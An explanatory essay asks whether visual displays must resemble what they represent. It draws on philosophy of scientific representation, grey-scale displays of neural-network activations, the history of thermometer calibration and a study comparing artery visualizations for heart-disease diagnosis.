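# Whether visual displays of a system's internal states must resemble what they represent

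## Resemblance, encoding and the rule for reading a display

A display is any visible output that people use to learn about something else. Thermometer readings, X-ray pictures, weather maps, graphs and pages with some words highlighted are all displays. The object, quantity or state that a display is about is its target. Some displays look like their targets. A colour photograph of a red bus, for example, is red where the bus is red. Many others cannot look like their targets, because the targets have no appearance. Temperature has no colour or outline, but people can read it from the column of liquid in a thermometer.

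Philosophers of art have long asked whether a display has to look like its target, and philosophers of science debated the question intensively in the first decade of this century, mostly with scientific models in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) requires any answer to at least allow people to reason from the representation to claims about the target, as a doctor infers a broken bone from a shadow on an X-ray film. The entry also rejects the idea that a representation is a copy or mirror image, and cites satires by Lewis Carroll and Jorge Luis Borges in which mapmakers produce a map as large as the country and the map is later abandoned.

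The question also comes up with neural networks, which are computing systems that learn from examples and are made of many simple connected parts. Researchers draw pictures of the numbers inside these systems, but those numbers, like temperature, have no appearance. Nobody can check a display of something invisible by comparing the two by eye, so the display has to be checked another way.

### Three relations between a mark and its target

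A display resembles its target if it looks the way the target looks, or would look if someone could see it. A paint shop's swatch of royal blue, for example, is itself royal blue. Structural correspondence is a mapping under which relations among the marks, such as order, distance or adjacency, match relations in the target, whatever the two look like. On a timeline, a longer stretch stands for a longer duration, although a duration has no visible length. An arbitrary code needs neither resemblance nor structural correspondence. Litmus paper turns red in acid, although redness has nothing in common with acidity. Chemistry rather than convention fixed that pairing, but the reader still has to learn it.

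Philosophers often use "resemblance" to mean more than similarity in appearance. Nguyen and Frigg (2022), in *Scientific Representation*, apply it to shared material features, such as colour and shape, and to shared structure. The narrower sense is more useful for displays, because someone who praises a scan for looking like the real thing is usually talking about appearance.

An encoding is a rule that assigns visible marks (a colour, a shade, a position, a length) to values of the target. A key is the rule a reader uses to turn those marks back into claims about the target.

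Most displays mix the three relations. Coloured pictures of the Mandelbrot set, a shape from fractal geometry, are an example. Each point of the picture stands for a number, which a computer feeds into a repeated calculation. If the results stay bounded, the point is black. If they grow without limit, the point gets a shade between yellow, for slow growth, and blue, for fast. Nguyen and Frigg call the association entirely conventional, since a speed of divergence is not similar to a colour. The choice of hues is conventional, but the shades are also ordered so that neighbouring shades stand for neighbouring speeds, which adds a structural correspondence to the code. A programmer could reverse the scale without losing information, provided that the reader knew.

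### Why likeness does not make a representation

The simplest theory of pictures is that "A represents B if and only if A appreciably resembles B". This wording, quoted in Toon's *Similarity and Scientific Representation* (2012), comes from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, who set out to refute the theory in *Languages of Art* (1968). He argued that resemblance and representation differ logically. Resemblance is symmetric, so if A resembles B, then B resembles A. But a photograph of cracks in an aeroplane's wing represents the wing, while the wing does not represent the photograph. Resemblance is also reflexive, since everything resembles itself, yet hardly anything is a picture of itself. Some later theorists, including the psychologist Amos Tversky, developed measures of similarity that are not symmetric, but the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* points out that this does not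 solve the problem of reflexivity.

Resemblances are also easy to find. Nguyen and Frigg note that a mug on a desk and a dog in a dog bed are both in East London. With a little ingenuity, anyone can find a feature that any two things share, so a theory that counts every resemblance as representation implies that everything represents everything.

The theory still fails if it is restricted to relevant likenesses. In 1981 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant that crawls across a patch of sand and happens to leave a line that looks like Winston Churchill's face, which is the relevant kind of likeness for a portrait. Putnam denied that the ant had made a picture of Churchill, because it had never seen him, had no connection with him and did not intend anything by the line. A later viewer can treat the line as a portrait, but then the viewer supplies the missing connection to Churchill.

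The more serious problem with similarity theories is that they can't account for error. Suppose a fault in an X-ray machine puts a dark line across the image of a healthy bone. The film is still a picture of that bone, but an inaccurate one. If likeness were what made it a picture of the bone, then the film would be a picture of nothing where the likeness failed, and no display could ever be wrong about its target. The philosopher Mauricio Suárez pressed this objection in 2003. A theory that rules out error is of no use to someone who wants to check a display, because checking only makes sense if the display can be about its target and still get it wrong.

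A model's target may also turn out not to exist. Nineteenth-century physicists built mechanical models of the ether, the medium they thought light travelled through. There is no ether, so the models could not resemble it, yet they plainly represented something.

### Giere's reply: people assert the likeness

The philosopher Ronald Giere gave the best defence of likeness by making representation depend on how people use an object, not on the object alone. As Toon reports it, Giere proposed studying the relation "S uses X to represent W for purposes P", where S is a scientist or a group of scientists, X is a model or diagram, and W is some part of the world. The users hypothesise that X is like W in particular respects and to a particular degree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* gives one of Giere's examples, in which positions and velocities in the earth-moon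 system are very close to those in a Newtonian model of two particles. Position and velocity are the respects, and "very close" is the degree.

This answers most of the objections. The ant's line does not represent Churchill, because nobody proposed that it was like him. A display can be about its target and still be wrong, because a hypothesis can be false. The relation has a direction, because people propose that the photograph is like the wing in order to inspect the wing. The ether remains a problem, because nobody can straightforwardly compare a model, truly or falsely, with something that does not exist.

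But in this version, something becomes a representation through the users' proposal rather than through likeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two remaining roles for likeness. It can mark a style, one way of representing among others, as when an illustrator draws a heart in its natural colours. It can also be a standard of accuracy. If the users proposed a likeness in shape, the drawing is accurate when the shapes agree. Giere conceded that exploiting similarities was "probably not the only way" to represent with a model.

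Toon thinks that the appeal to users is promising but that Giere's version of it still fails to capture what scientists do with a model. One of his examples shows how hard it is to add likeness to such an account. Crick and Watson's metal model of DNA stands for the molecule, and so does the abbreviation "D.N.A." in their printed paper. Similarity alone doesn't distinguish the model from the abbreviation, because the printed letters are also similar to the molecule in that both contain carbon and are smaller than five centimetres.

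Nguyen and Frigg test likeness as a standard of accuracy on a case where the likeness is about as close as it could be, a scale model of a ship. A shipbuilder wants to know how much resistance a liner will meet at a certain speed, and tows a model one hundredth of its length through a tank. The British engineer William Froude worked out the method in the nineteenth century. He split the resistance into friction, which he calculated from a formula, and the resistance that comes from making waves, which he got from the model. To produce the same pattern of waves as the ship, the model has to move at the ship's speed times the square root of the ratio of the lengths, here one tenth. Wave resistance then grows with the amount of water each hull displaces, so the ship's is 100 × 100 × 100, or one million, times the model's, and a shipbuilder who multiplied by only a hundred would get a figure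 ten thousand times too low.

Someone who defends resemblance can answer that the hull and waves have the same shape for the model and the ship, and that Froude's rule depends on this. Nguyen and Frigg grant the point, but reply that the shipbuilder cannot learn from the likeness what to do with the numbers. I see no answer to that reply for displays in general, because even when a rule requires a shared shape, someone still has to find the rule.

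### Matching structures

Perhaps a display should resemble what it represents in structure rather than in appearance. On the structuralist view, a model represents its target because its parts are related to each other in the same way as the target's parts. A structure here is a set of objects together with relations on that set, and a relation is just a list of which objects stand in it. Nguyen and Frigg compare a grandfather, his daughter and her son, under the relation "is younger than", with three books under the relation "has fewer pages than". The two structures are the same, even though the family does not look like the books.

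An isomorphism is a perfect match. It pairs every object of one structure with exactly one object of the other and leaves none over, in such a way that a relation holds in the one exactly when its counterpart holds in the other. A homomorphism is looser. Call the structures A and B. A homomorphism is a function h that sends each object of A to an object of B and meets one condition for every relation R of A and its counterpart R′ in B:

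if R(a₁, …, aₙ) holds in A, then R′(h(a₁), …, h(aₙ)) holds in B.

As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, h need not be one-to-one, so it may map several objects of A to the same object of B, and B may contain objects to which h maps nothing. On a weather map with five colour bands, for example, towns at 11 and 13 degrees may both be orange, but a town that is no warmer than another never gets a warmer band.

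The view explains how a reader can apply a finding about a display to its target, and why mathematics helps describe the world. But it also has most of the problems of likeness. Isomorphism is symmetric and reflexive, and on the simple version of the view, a structure that fails to match its target doesn't represent it at all.

Structural matches are also too easy to find. A swinging pendulum has the same mathematical structure as a certain electric circuit, and the inverse-square law fits gravity, electric attraction and the fading of light with distance. So structure alone cannot settle which of these a display is about. The mathematician Max Newman raised a more radical objection in 1928, which six grey squares can illustrate. Suppose the squares are ordered from dark to light, and each is paired with a different one of any six coins. There are 720 ways to do this (6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 ×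 1), and for each of them some relation among the coins copies the order of the squares exactly. The relation is just a list of pairs of coins and may mean nothing to anybody, but the structuralist's definition requires nothing more, so the squares match the coins in all 720 ways.

The match becomes informative once somebody names the relation beforehand, such as "is lighter in weight than". If the coins all differ in weight, a random pairing has only one chance in 720 of getting that order right. Structuralists have therefore, like Giere, brought in a user who states which structures are supposed to match. Structure, like likeness, then becomes a style of representation or a standard of accuracy.

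### What the conventions of a figure add

Most of this argument is about models, but in the encyclopedia article *Visual Representation*, the philosopher Laura Perini applies Goodman's ideas to the figures scientists print. She argues that no figure conveys anything until a reader applies the conventions of the system it belongs to. A grey patch in a watercolour means something different from the same grey in a black-and-white photograph. Viewers rarely notice that they are applying a convention, because they learned it long ago.

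However, she does not treat visual representation as purely conventional. In every visual system, some spatial relations on the page carry meaning. In a ball-and-stick drawing of a molecule, they stand for spatial relations among atoms, while in a graph of gas volume against pressure, they stand for relations between two properties, neither of which is a location. Once the convention settles which spatial relations count, the reader can see things in the figure that nobody stated explicitly.

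Perini separates diagrams from pictures such as electron micrographs on this basis. A chemist's diagram combines a small set of letters and lines, much as a sentence combines words. In a micrograph, every small difference in the shape of a light area counts as a difference in what the image shows. A technician makes a micrograph by staining a thin slice of tissue with a substance that deflects electrons and does not mix with the biological material. Unstained areas let electrons through and appear light. A reader who knows this rule can interpret a shape that no one has seen before, which matters a great deal when the target cannot be seen any other way.

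The same process gives the micrograph its authority as evidence, because the sample helped cause the pattern. That authority depends on a good stain and a working machine, since a fault in either can produce an equally convincing image. A lifelike style doesn't make a figure more accurate either. Perini cites Bert Hall's comparison of realistic drawings that get human anatomy wrong with very schematic diagrams that get it right. Schematic figures leave things out, but an omission is an error only if the figure's conventions require the missing detail to be shown.

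### Four conditions, on the London Tube map

Frigg and Nguyen put the rule for reading at the centre of their own theory, DEKI, which is named after its four conditions: denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. They state the theory for scientific models and expect it to hold largely for other representations that carry information about a target. The map of the London Underground, which they use against the resemblance view, illustrates all four conditions.

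The map must denote its target, which means it stands for the target as a name stands for a person. The Tube map denotes the Underground, and each dot on it denotes a station. The map must also exemplify certain features, which means that it has them and refers to them. A paint swatch has a colour, a weight and a shape, but in a paint shop it refers only to the colour. The Tube map exemplifies the way its dots connect and the colours of its lines. It does not exemplify the distances between its dots, so they are not a reliable guide for planning a walk.

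The key then turns features of the map into features that the Underground might have. Red stands for the Central line, light blue for the Victoria line, and a connection between dots for a connection between stations. The key therefore combines an arbitrary code, for the colours, with a structural correspondence, for the connections. The last condition is imputation, which means that someone ascribes the resulting features to the target. A traveller at Leyton who wants to reach Victoria concludes that the Central line goes to Oxford Circus and that the Victoria line goes on from there. If engineers have closed the line that morning, the conclusion is false, but the map is still a map of the Underground.

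Nguyen and Frigg argue that a traveller needs to know which line each colour stands for. This is their answer to the objection that the colours only have to differ, and that the map and the railway share this difference. If the traveller knew only that a different colour meant a different line, she could change at Oxford Circus and end up on the Bakerloo line. She has to know which colour is paired with which line, and that pairing is not based on likeness. They add that a key may use likeness where it is available, but the theory does not require it.

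A harder objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Jared Millson and Mark Risjord, is that DEKI cannot distinguish justified inferences from unjustified ones. If someone swaps the key's entries for red and light blue, the map and its faulty key still meet all four conditions but send people to the wrong platforms. Nguyen and Frigg describe the key as a blank that the users of each representation have to fill. That seems fair for a theory of what representation is, but it means the theory shows where a check is needed without supplying one. The check has to come from calibration, the work of establishing which value each reading stands for.

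### Six activations in grey

A neural network does its calculations in units. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight the network learned in training, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation for that input. In one common design, the function replaces negative sums with zero and leaves the others unchanged. With inputs 0.5 and 1.0 and weights 0.6 and 1.0, the sum is 1.3, which is positive, so the activation is also 1.3. In networks that process images, researchers also treat a channel as a unit. A channel is a group of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the image.

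Suppose that a researcher shows a network six photographs and notes the activation of one unit for each. All six values lie between 0 and 2. She wants to draw them as six squares on a screen that offers 256 levels of grey, from 0 for black to 255 for white. Her encoding multiplies the activation a by 255/2 and rounds to the nearest whole number:

g = round(127.5 × a)

The key runs the other way and divides the grey level by 127.5.

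| Activation | 127.5 × activation | Grey level | Activation recovered | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.410 | 52.28 | 52 | 0.408 | −0.002 |
| 0.750 | 95.63 | 96 | 0.753 | +0.003 |
| 1.300 | 165.75 | 166 | 1.302 | +0.002 |
| 1.303 | 166.13 | 166 | 1.302 | −0.001 |
| 2.000 | 255.00 | 255 | 2.000 | 0.000 |

A reader can recover every activation from the squares to within 0.004, half of one grey step, even though activations are not themselves pale or dark. Reading the display therefore does not depend on resemblance. Rounding does lose some information. In the fourth and fifth rows, the activations 1.300 and 1.303 share a grey level, so a reader cannot tell them apart. Structuralists would call the encoding a homomorphism for the relation "is no greater than", but not an isomorphism. With only 16 greys, more information is lost, and a reader would recover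 0.750 as 0.800.

Clipping is worse than rounding because the researcher can work out the largest possible rounding error in advance, but a clipping error has no upper limit. If a seventh photograph drives the unit to 2.6, the formula gives a level above 255, the screen's maximum, so the program paints the square white. The key then gives 2.0 for that square, as it would if the activation were 5 or 50.

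She could also scramble the scale and give each of the 256 levels its own colour from a random list. A computer with the list would recover the same six numbers, but a person looking at the squares would no longer see which activation was the largest. For a reader with the key, a structural correspondence adds no information over an arbitrary code. It does make the order visible at a glance, which is usually why people draw displays.

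Even the orderly grey scale is misleading without the key. Some programs rescale each picture so that its largest value is always white. White can then mean 2.0 in one picture and 0.2 in the next, and a reader who compares the two without knowing their ranges will mistake a weak response for a strong one.

### Two targets in one network

The six squares represent activations, which are numbers in a computer's memory. Anyone with access to the network can print these numbers to the last digit stored. The activations therefore have a ground truth, meaning a correct answer that people can get without the display. If a square is the wrong grey, people can find the error by comparing it with the printed number.

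But researchers usually draw such squares to learn what the activations represent or what they do in the network, rather than out of interest in the numbers. Suppose the three highest values came from photographs of a dog on a lawn, and the three lowest from photographs with neither dog nor lawn. The unit may respond to dogs, to grass, or to a patch of brown against green. The squares and the numbers behind them are the same in each case, so a finer grey scale would not help to tell these possibilities apart.

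The researcher needs more than the display to choose between these readings. She can test what the unit responds to by showing the network a dog on a carpet and then an empty lawn. To find out whether the network uses the unit, she can run an intervention test, in which she sets the unit's activation to zero and checks whether the network's answer changes from "dog" to something else. This second test is needed because a unit may respond reliably to dogs without affecting the network's answer.

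In DEKI's terms, the same set of squares has two keys. The first converts the squares back into activations by inverting a formula that the researcher wrote herself. The second, which interprets a pale square as "the network has detected a dog", is a hypothesis about the network. It can fail as the ether models did, because the network may contain nothing that corresponds to the feature it names (a property of the input that the network supposedly represents). Similarly, someone with a ruler can measure the column in a thermometer to a fraction of a millimetre without learning how hot the room is.

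## The thermometer: checking a reading when the quantity cannot be seen

People trust thermometers more than most other displays, although nobody can see the temperature to check the reading against it. The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how scientists came to have good reasons for that trust without known correct temperatures to compare readings with.

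### Three displays of 25 degrees

Suppose a column thermometer has its 0 °C mark 40 millimetres up the stem and its 100 °C mark at 240 millimetres. Each degree takes up 2 millimetres, so at 25 °C the column stands at 90 millimetres. A dial thermometer often contains a coil of two metals that expand by different amounts as they warm, which makes the coil turn a pointer. If the pointer sweeps through 270 degrees of arc between 0 °C and 100 °C, then at 25 °C it stands 67.5 degrees of arc from its 0 °C position. A strip thermometer, like those people stick on aquariums, has a row of numbered patches that each change colour in a narrow range of temperatures. At 25 °C the patch numbered 25 turns green and the others stay dark.

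The three displays look nothing like each other, or like warmth, but with the right key they all give the same reading. The column and the dial correspond structurally to temperature, since a longer column or a larger angle means a higher temperature. The colour on the strip only shows which number to read. The strip is also coarser, since one patch may cover two degrees.

Reading a temperature from a mark on the stem seems easy because it relies on an unseen worldwide system of standards, as an article in Instrumentation & Measurement Magazine notes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes an indication, which is a state of the instrument (such as a column 90 millimetres high), from an outcome, which is a claim about the object being measured (such as "this water is at 25 °C, give or take half a degree").

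### Making a fixed point

A maker needs fixed points to number a scale, events that always happen at the same temperature. Early makers did not agree on any. The astronomer Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that each workman graduated his thermometers by his own private standards, according to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on Chang's book. At the start of the eighteenth century, scales had from 50 to 300 degrees, and *Eighteenth-Century Development of Temperature Scales* mentions reference points as different as the freezing of water and the melting of butter.

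An instrument without numbers is enough to start looking for a fixed point, even though showing that a point is fixed seems to require a thermometer. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, describes how people noticed that fluids generally expand when things feel hotter, and built thermoscopes, which show whether one thing is warmer than another but not by how much. If a thermoscope's column returns to the same height whenever ice melts, melting ice is a candidate for a fixed point. People could also use the thermoscope to correct their senses, although they had first relied on those senses to trust it. Caves feel warmer in winter than in summer, but a thermoscope shows that they are colder.

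Boiling water was a poor fixed point until people learned how to handle it. In 1776 the Royal Society appointed a committee on thermometers, because even the best ones differed by several degrees Fahrenheit in where they marked water's boiling point. Air pressure explained part of the difference, but how the water boiled also seemed to matter. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove its dissolved air. As Granados Mateo recounts in *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026), that water reached 112.2 °C at normal pressure before it boiled explosively.

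Scientists solved this by hanging the thermometer in the steam above the water and specifying the pressure and the vessel. Chang concludes that if defensible fixed points do not occur in nature, people have to manufacture them. By this he means that scientists found the conditions under which the boiling point stays constant, not that they invented it.

### Which fluid expands evenly

Two fixed points settle only two readings. To fill in the rest, a maker measures the column's length L₀ in melting ice and L₁₀₀ in steam, and divides the distance between them evenly. This amounts to the formula

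T = 100 × (L − L₀) / (L₁₀₀ − L₀),

where L is the length of the column and T is the reading. The formula is correct if the fluid in the tube expands by the same amount for every degree. Chang gives readings for three fluids, all of which makers had numbered in this way:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

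The thermometers agree at the ends of their scales because their makers set them to. In a bath where the mercury stands halfway up its scale, the alcohol stands at 44 per cent of its scale and the water at only 26 per cent. The makers made no mistake, and each column correctly shows the volume of its fluid, but at most one of the three can show the correct temperature.

Chang explains why an experiment can't decide between them. He calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "to do with laws"). Scientists cannot directly observe the quantity they want to know, X, here the temperature. They have to infer it from something they can observe, Y, here the length of the column, using a law of the form X = f(Y). To find or test that law, they would have to compare values of Y with values of X, but they have no values of X until they have a thermometer they can trust. For the mercury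 column, somebody would have to put it in a bath known to be at exactly 50 °C and see whether it stood halfway.

De Luc thought he could make a bath of known temperature by mixing equal amounts of water at the freezing point and the boiling point. The mixture should be halfway between them. His scale had 80 degrees between the two points, so the mixture should have read 40. His mercury thermometer gave 38.6, olive oil 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. Mercury came closest, and he concluded that it was the best of these liquids for thermometers.

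But the calculation assumes that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it warms. The English chemist John Dalton denied this and argued in 1808 that the mixtures must be hotter than De Luc had calculated. The French mineralogist René-Just Haüy had meanwhile used another theory of heat to argue that they must be cooler. An experimenter needs a thermometer to measure how much heat water takes up at each degree, so De Luc's method was still circular.

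The physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach held in *Critique of the Concept of Temperature* that thermal states exist in nature but that numbering them rests on a convention. He thought people who looked for the "real temperature" behind the readings were chasing a sort of Platonic Idea. On his view, the question of which fluid expands evenly has no answer until somebody chooses a standard fluid, and after that the answer is trivial. Tal (2013) replies in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* that this neglects the experiments that guided the actual choice. Scientists picked air after the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault had shown that some thermometers give much more reproducible results than others, not because air was convenient.

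### Regnault compares thermometers with their own kind

Regnault, who published his main results in 1847, set a weaker requirement than De Luc had. He asked whether thermometers of the same type agree with each other when the experimenter varies some detail of their construction, without trying to show that any of them was right. Chang calls this agreement comparability. If two mercury thermometers give different readings in the same bath, there is no single mercury-thermometer reading that could be the bath's temperature.

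Regnault's measurements, reproduced in NYU's slides, show that mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed. When an air thermometer read 250 °C, mercury in crystal from Choisy-le-Roi read 253.00 °C and mercury in ordinary glass read 250.05 °C. At 350 °C, the two mercury readings were 360.50 °C and 354.00 °C, a gap of 6.5 degrees. The glass matters because it also expands, so the mercury column shows the difference between the two expansions. Air expands about twenty times as much as mercury when heated, so the glass affects an air thermometer far less.

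For air, Regnault varied the density. He read the temperature from the pressure of air in a closed vessel, and he filled one vessel with air about 30 per cent denser than in the other. Between melting ice and the hottest bath, the pressure of the denser air rose from 762.75 to 1,696.86 millimetres of mercury, and that of the thinner air from 583.07 to 1,296.72. Each pressure rose to about 2.22 times its starting value. The two vessels gave temperatures of 339.68 °C and 339.39 °C, and this difference of 0.29 degrees was the largest in the series.

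Some of the air in Regnault's apparatus sat in thin tubes outside the hot bath, and he measured its temperature with mercury thermometers, the type he was about to discredit. Chang defends this, though it looks circular. The tubes held little air, so an error in its measured temperature hardly changed the result, and they stayed at temperatures where mercury and air thermometers nearly agree. The test also depended only on whether the final readings matched, not on how the experimenter had arrived at them.

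The test assumes only what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. He thinks that neither logic nor experience can prove this, but a quantity with two values at once would hardly be a quantity. Because the test assumes so little, a failure is hard to dismiss. A pass proves less, because Regnault might have found two types of thermometer that were each consistent within the type but disagreed with each other, and the test could not have chosen between them. This was a real possibility, since a thermometer filled with sulfuric acid gas gave 317.73 °C when an air thermometer gave 320.68 °C.

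### A scale that mentions no fluid

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a definition of temperature that did not depend on any particular substance. He based it on an ideal heat engine, which takes in heat at a high temperature, does some work and gives out the remaining heat at a low temperature. In the version he settled on in 1854, the ratio of the two temperatures is the ratio of the two quantities of heat:

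T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

If the engine takes in 400 joules of heat and gives out 300, the hotter body's temperature, measured from absolute zero, is four thirds of the cooler body's. The definition does not involve mercury, alcohol or air. But nobody can build an ideal engine, so people still had to link the new scale to instruments they could use.

Gas thermometers can approximate Thomson's temperature. For an ideal gas, whose particles would not attract or repel each other, pressure at constant volume is exactly proportional to that temperature. Real gases deviate slightly, and to find out by how much, Thomson and James Joule forced gases through a porous plug. An ideal gas would come out as warm as it went in, while air cools by about a quarter of a degree for each atmosphere of pressure it loses. From such changes, they could estimate how much to correct the readings of a thermometer filled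 with a real gas.

Measuring that cooling required a thermometer, so the circle appears again, but it does less damage this time. If the thermometer's degrees are 1 per cent too large, the error in measuring a quarter of a degree is only 0.0025 degrees, so the experimenter can use a slightly faulty thermometer to work out a correction much finer than the fault. She can then correct the thermometer and repeat the measurement. Chang calls this kind of process epistemic iteration. People start from a standard they have no proof of and use it to produce results that lead them to correct the standard.

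### Coordination and modelling

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen describes the history of the thermometer as a problem of coordination, that is, of linking a term in a theory to a procedure that gives it values. Finding out whether a fluid expands evenly with temperature requires measuring temperature, but before the first thermometer, he remarks in a passage Isaac quotes, "there is no thermometer to settle that question!" Someone who asks whether the readings match the quantity itself is imagining a god-like view of theory, nature and measuring practice as separate things.

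Van Fraassen does not conclude that the readings are arbitrary. With today's physics, we can explain why air did better than mercury. At each stage, scientists also had reasons to prefer the next standard, based on the theories and instruments they already had. They settled what temperature is at the same time as they settled what counts as measuring it. The process seems unjustified only to someone who demands a starting point without any assumptions.

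Eran Tal bases his account on what laboratories do now. *Calibration* (Tal, 2017) describes calibration as establishing a reliable relation between the final states of a measuring process and features of the measured object. To find that relation, people need a model of how the object, the instrument and the surroundings affect each other.

Corrections to an ordinary mercury thermometer show what such a model does. Suppose the bulb is in a hot oil bath and the column stands at 200 °C, but the upper 150 degrees' worth of mercury sticks out into cooler air and has an average temperature of 40 °C. That mercury has expanded less than it would have in the oil, so the column is too short. The usual correction multiplies the exposed length in degrees by the difference in temperature and by 0.00016, the amount by which mercury outgrows its glass for each degree:

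0.00016 × 150 × (200 − 40) = 3.84

The bath is therefore at about 203.8 °C. If the whole column had been in the oil, the same mark would have meant 200 °C. The same indication can give different outcomes because the key includes a model of the situation as well as the numbers printed on the stem.

The best clocks work in a similar way. The definition of the second refers to caesium atoms at absolute zero, where no clock can run, so physicists use a model to correct for the difference. Official world time is a weighted average of many atomic clocks, which gives more weight to clocks that have stayed close to earlier averages. Tal concludes that this kind of success is primarily knowledge about how instruments behave, and that nobody can separate how much of a standard's stability is due to people from how much is due to nature.

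### When every instrument is wrong in the same way

Instruments checked against each other may all be wrong in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this objection about averages, which do not cancel out a bias that every measurement shares. Ten thermometers with their stems sticking out of the oil will all read 200 °C, and so average 200 °C, when the bath is at 203.8 °C.

Regnault's test cannot detect an error shared by all thermometers of the same type. Well-made alcohol thermometers could all read 44 °C in a bath where mercury thermometers read 50 °C. His air thermometers, too, might all have deviated from an even scale by the same amount, and according to NYU's slides, he did not establish that air expands linearly with temperature. In eighteenth-century Siberia, mercury thermometers gave absurdly low readings because the mercury had frozen and shrunk, and a second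 mercury thermometer would have frozen as well.

The best available check seems to be comparing instruments that would go wrong for different reasons. The French physicist Claude Pouillet did this when he measured the freezing point of mercury. He used an air thermometer, several alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, a junction of two metals (bismuth and copper, in his case) that produces a voltage when heated or cooled. Their readings converged on about −40 °C, close to the modern value of −38.8 °C. To give the same wrong answer, the air, alcohol and metals would all have had to behave irregularly in the cold by matching amounts.

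Such agreement counts for less if the instruments are not independent. If an experimenter marked the thermocouple's scale by comparing it with the air thermometer, the thermocouple will share any fault in the air thermometer, at least over the range of the comparison. Shared assumptions also limit what agreement can show. Isaac discusses Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin got it from the jiggling of small grains in a liquid and Robert Millikan from the charge on oil drops, and the values agreed. Isaac counts this as strong evidence for the number, but not as the same kind of evidence that matter is made of particles, because all the methods assumed that it is.

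Isaac uses such cases against Chang and van Fraassen. Chang holds that truth, understood as correspondence to reality, is out of reach, and that progress consists in greater coherence. Isaac grants that measurement involves circularity, but argues that methods with different assumptions could not converge on one precise number unless something in the world kept it stable. This seems right for the freezing point of mercury. His argument supports a modest realism, in which the world contains a stable point that the instruments have detected, while the theory of what they measure remains open to revision.

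Tal defines accuracy without appealing to a true value. A result is accurate if the values that people can reasonably attribute to the quantity, given their evidence and models, lie close together. A laboratory can evaluate accuracy in this sense, but if all the models omit the same effect, the values will lie close together and still be wrong. Makers of images can test their method on simulated data, for which they know the right answer, but a thermometer maker has only a few fixed points.

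The protection is weakest in ranges where no one has made comparisons. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns by how much small pieces of clay shrank, and his critics said, correctly, that his figures were far too high. Chang judges that each of the critics' own standards was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other. Even half a century later, Regnault's comparisons stopped at about 340 °C, well below the temperature of a pottery kiln.

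## Stress in an artery wall: a lifelike model against a flat diagram

Endothelial shear stress is the friction of flowing blood against the artery wall. Plaques, which are fatty deposits, tend to form where this stress is low, and some of them rupture and cause heart attacks. Doctors who study heart disease may need to read thousands of stress values, one for each spot on the walls of the arteries that feed the heart. A display can look like the artery, but it has to encode the stress because stress has no appearance.

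Nobody can measure this stress throughout a living patient's arteries, so researchers reconstruct the arteries from a CT scan, which builds a three-dimensional image from X-rays, and then simulate the blood flow on a computer. Borkin, Gajos and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of Artery Visualizations for Heart Disease Diagnosis*, tested how well 21 Harvard medical students could read displays of the results.

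### Two shapes and two colour scales

The lifelike display was a three-dimensional model of the arteries that students could rotate on the screen, with the stress shown as colour on its surface. The flat display was a tree diagram in which each artery became a strip, as if someone had slit the vessel lengthwise and opened it out. The strip's length and width matched the artery's length and circumference. Lines joined the strips where the arteries branched. The diagram left out the arteries' bends and positions in space.

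The flat diagram still looked somewhat like an artery, so the experiment compared a more lifelike display with a less lifelike one. The team had first interviewed ten doctors and medical researchers, who preferred strips that were symmetrical about a centre line, much as an artery looks when cut open for study. They also wanted the lines to run in the direction of the blood flow.

One colour scale was the rainbow, the standard in the medical literature. The other was a diverging scale, made of two ramps of lightness that met at white. It ran from red for low stress to black for high stress. All but one of the people interviewed liked the rainbow best, mainly because they were used to it. Most objected to a plain grey scale, even though it showed fine detail, because they take a black-and-white picture to be a raw scan. A grey display would have suggested to them that the shades showed scan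 data rather than stress.

### Which change helped

Each student saw both shapes but only one of the colour scales. After two practice images, the student had to click on or circle every region of low stress in six test images. Borkin and colleagues compared the responses with answer keys from specialists in cardiovascular imaging. The keys established what the displays showed, but not the actual stress in the patients' arteries, so a student could get a perfect score even if the simulation was wrong.

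| Shape | Colours | Low-stress regions found | Seconds per region found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelike model | Rainbow | 39% | 10.2 |
| Lifelike model | Red–white–black | 71% | 5.6 |
| Flat diagram | Rainbow | 62% | 2.6 |
| Flat diagram | Red–white–black | 91% | 2.4 |

The figure of 71 per cent comes from Shi, Vardhan and Randles (2022), who quote it beside their own results in *The Role of Immersion for Improving Extended Reality Analysis*. It fits the improvement of about 82 per cent that Borkin and colleagues report for the new colours on the lifelike model, since 39 × 1.82 is about 71.

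Together, the two changes added 52 percentage points. The new colours added 32 points on the lifelike model and 29 on the flat diagram. Flattening the model added 23 points with the rainbow colours and 20 with the new ones. So about 30 of the 52 points came from the colours and a little over 20 from the flattening.

The display's shape affected speed more than its colours did. Flattening the model without changing its colours cut the time per region from 10.2 seconds to 2.6. The new colours nearly halved the time on the lifelike model but made no significant difference on the flat diagram.

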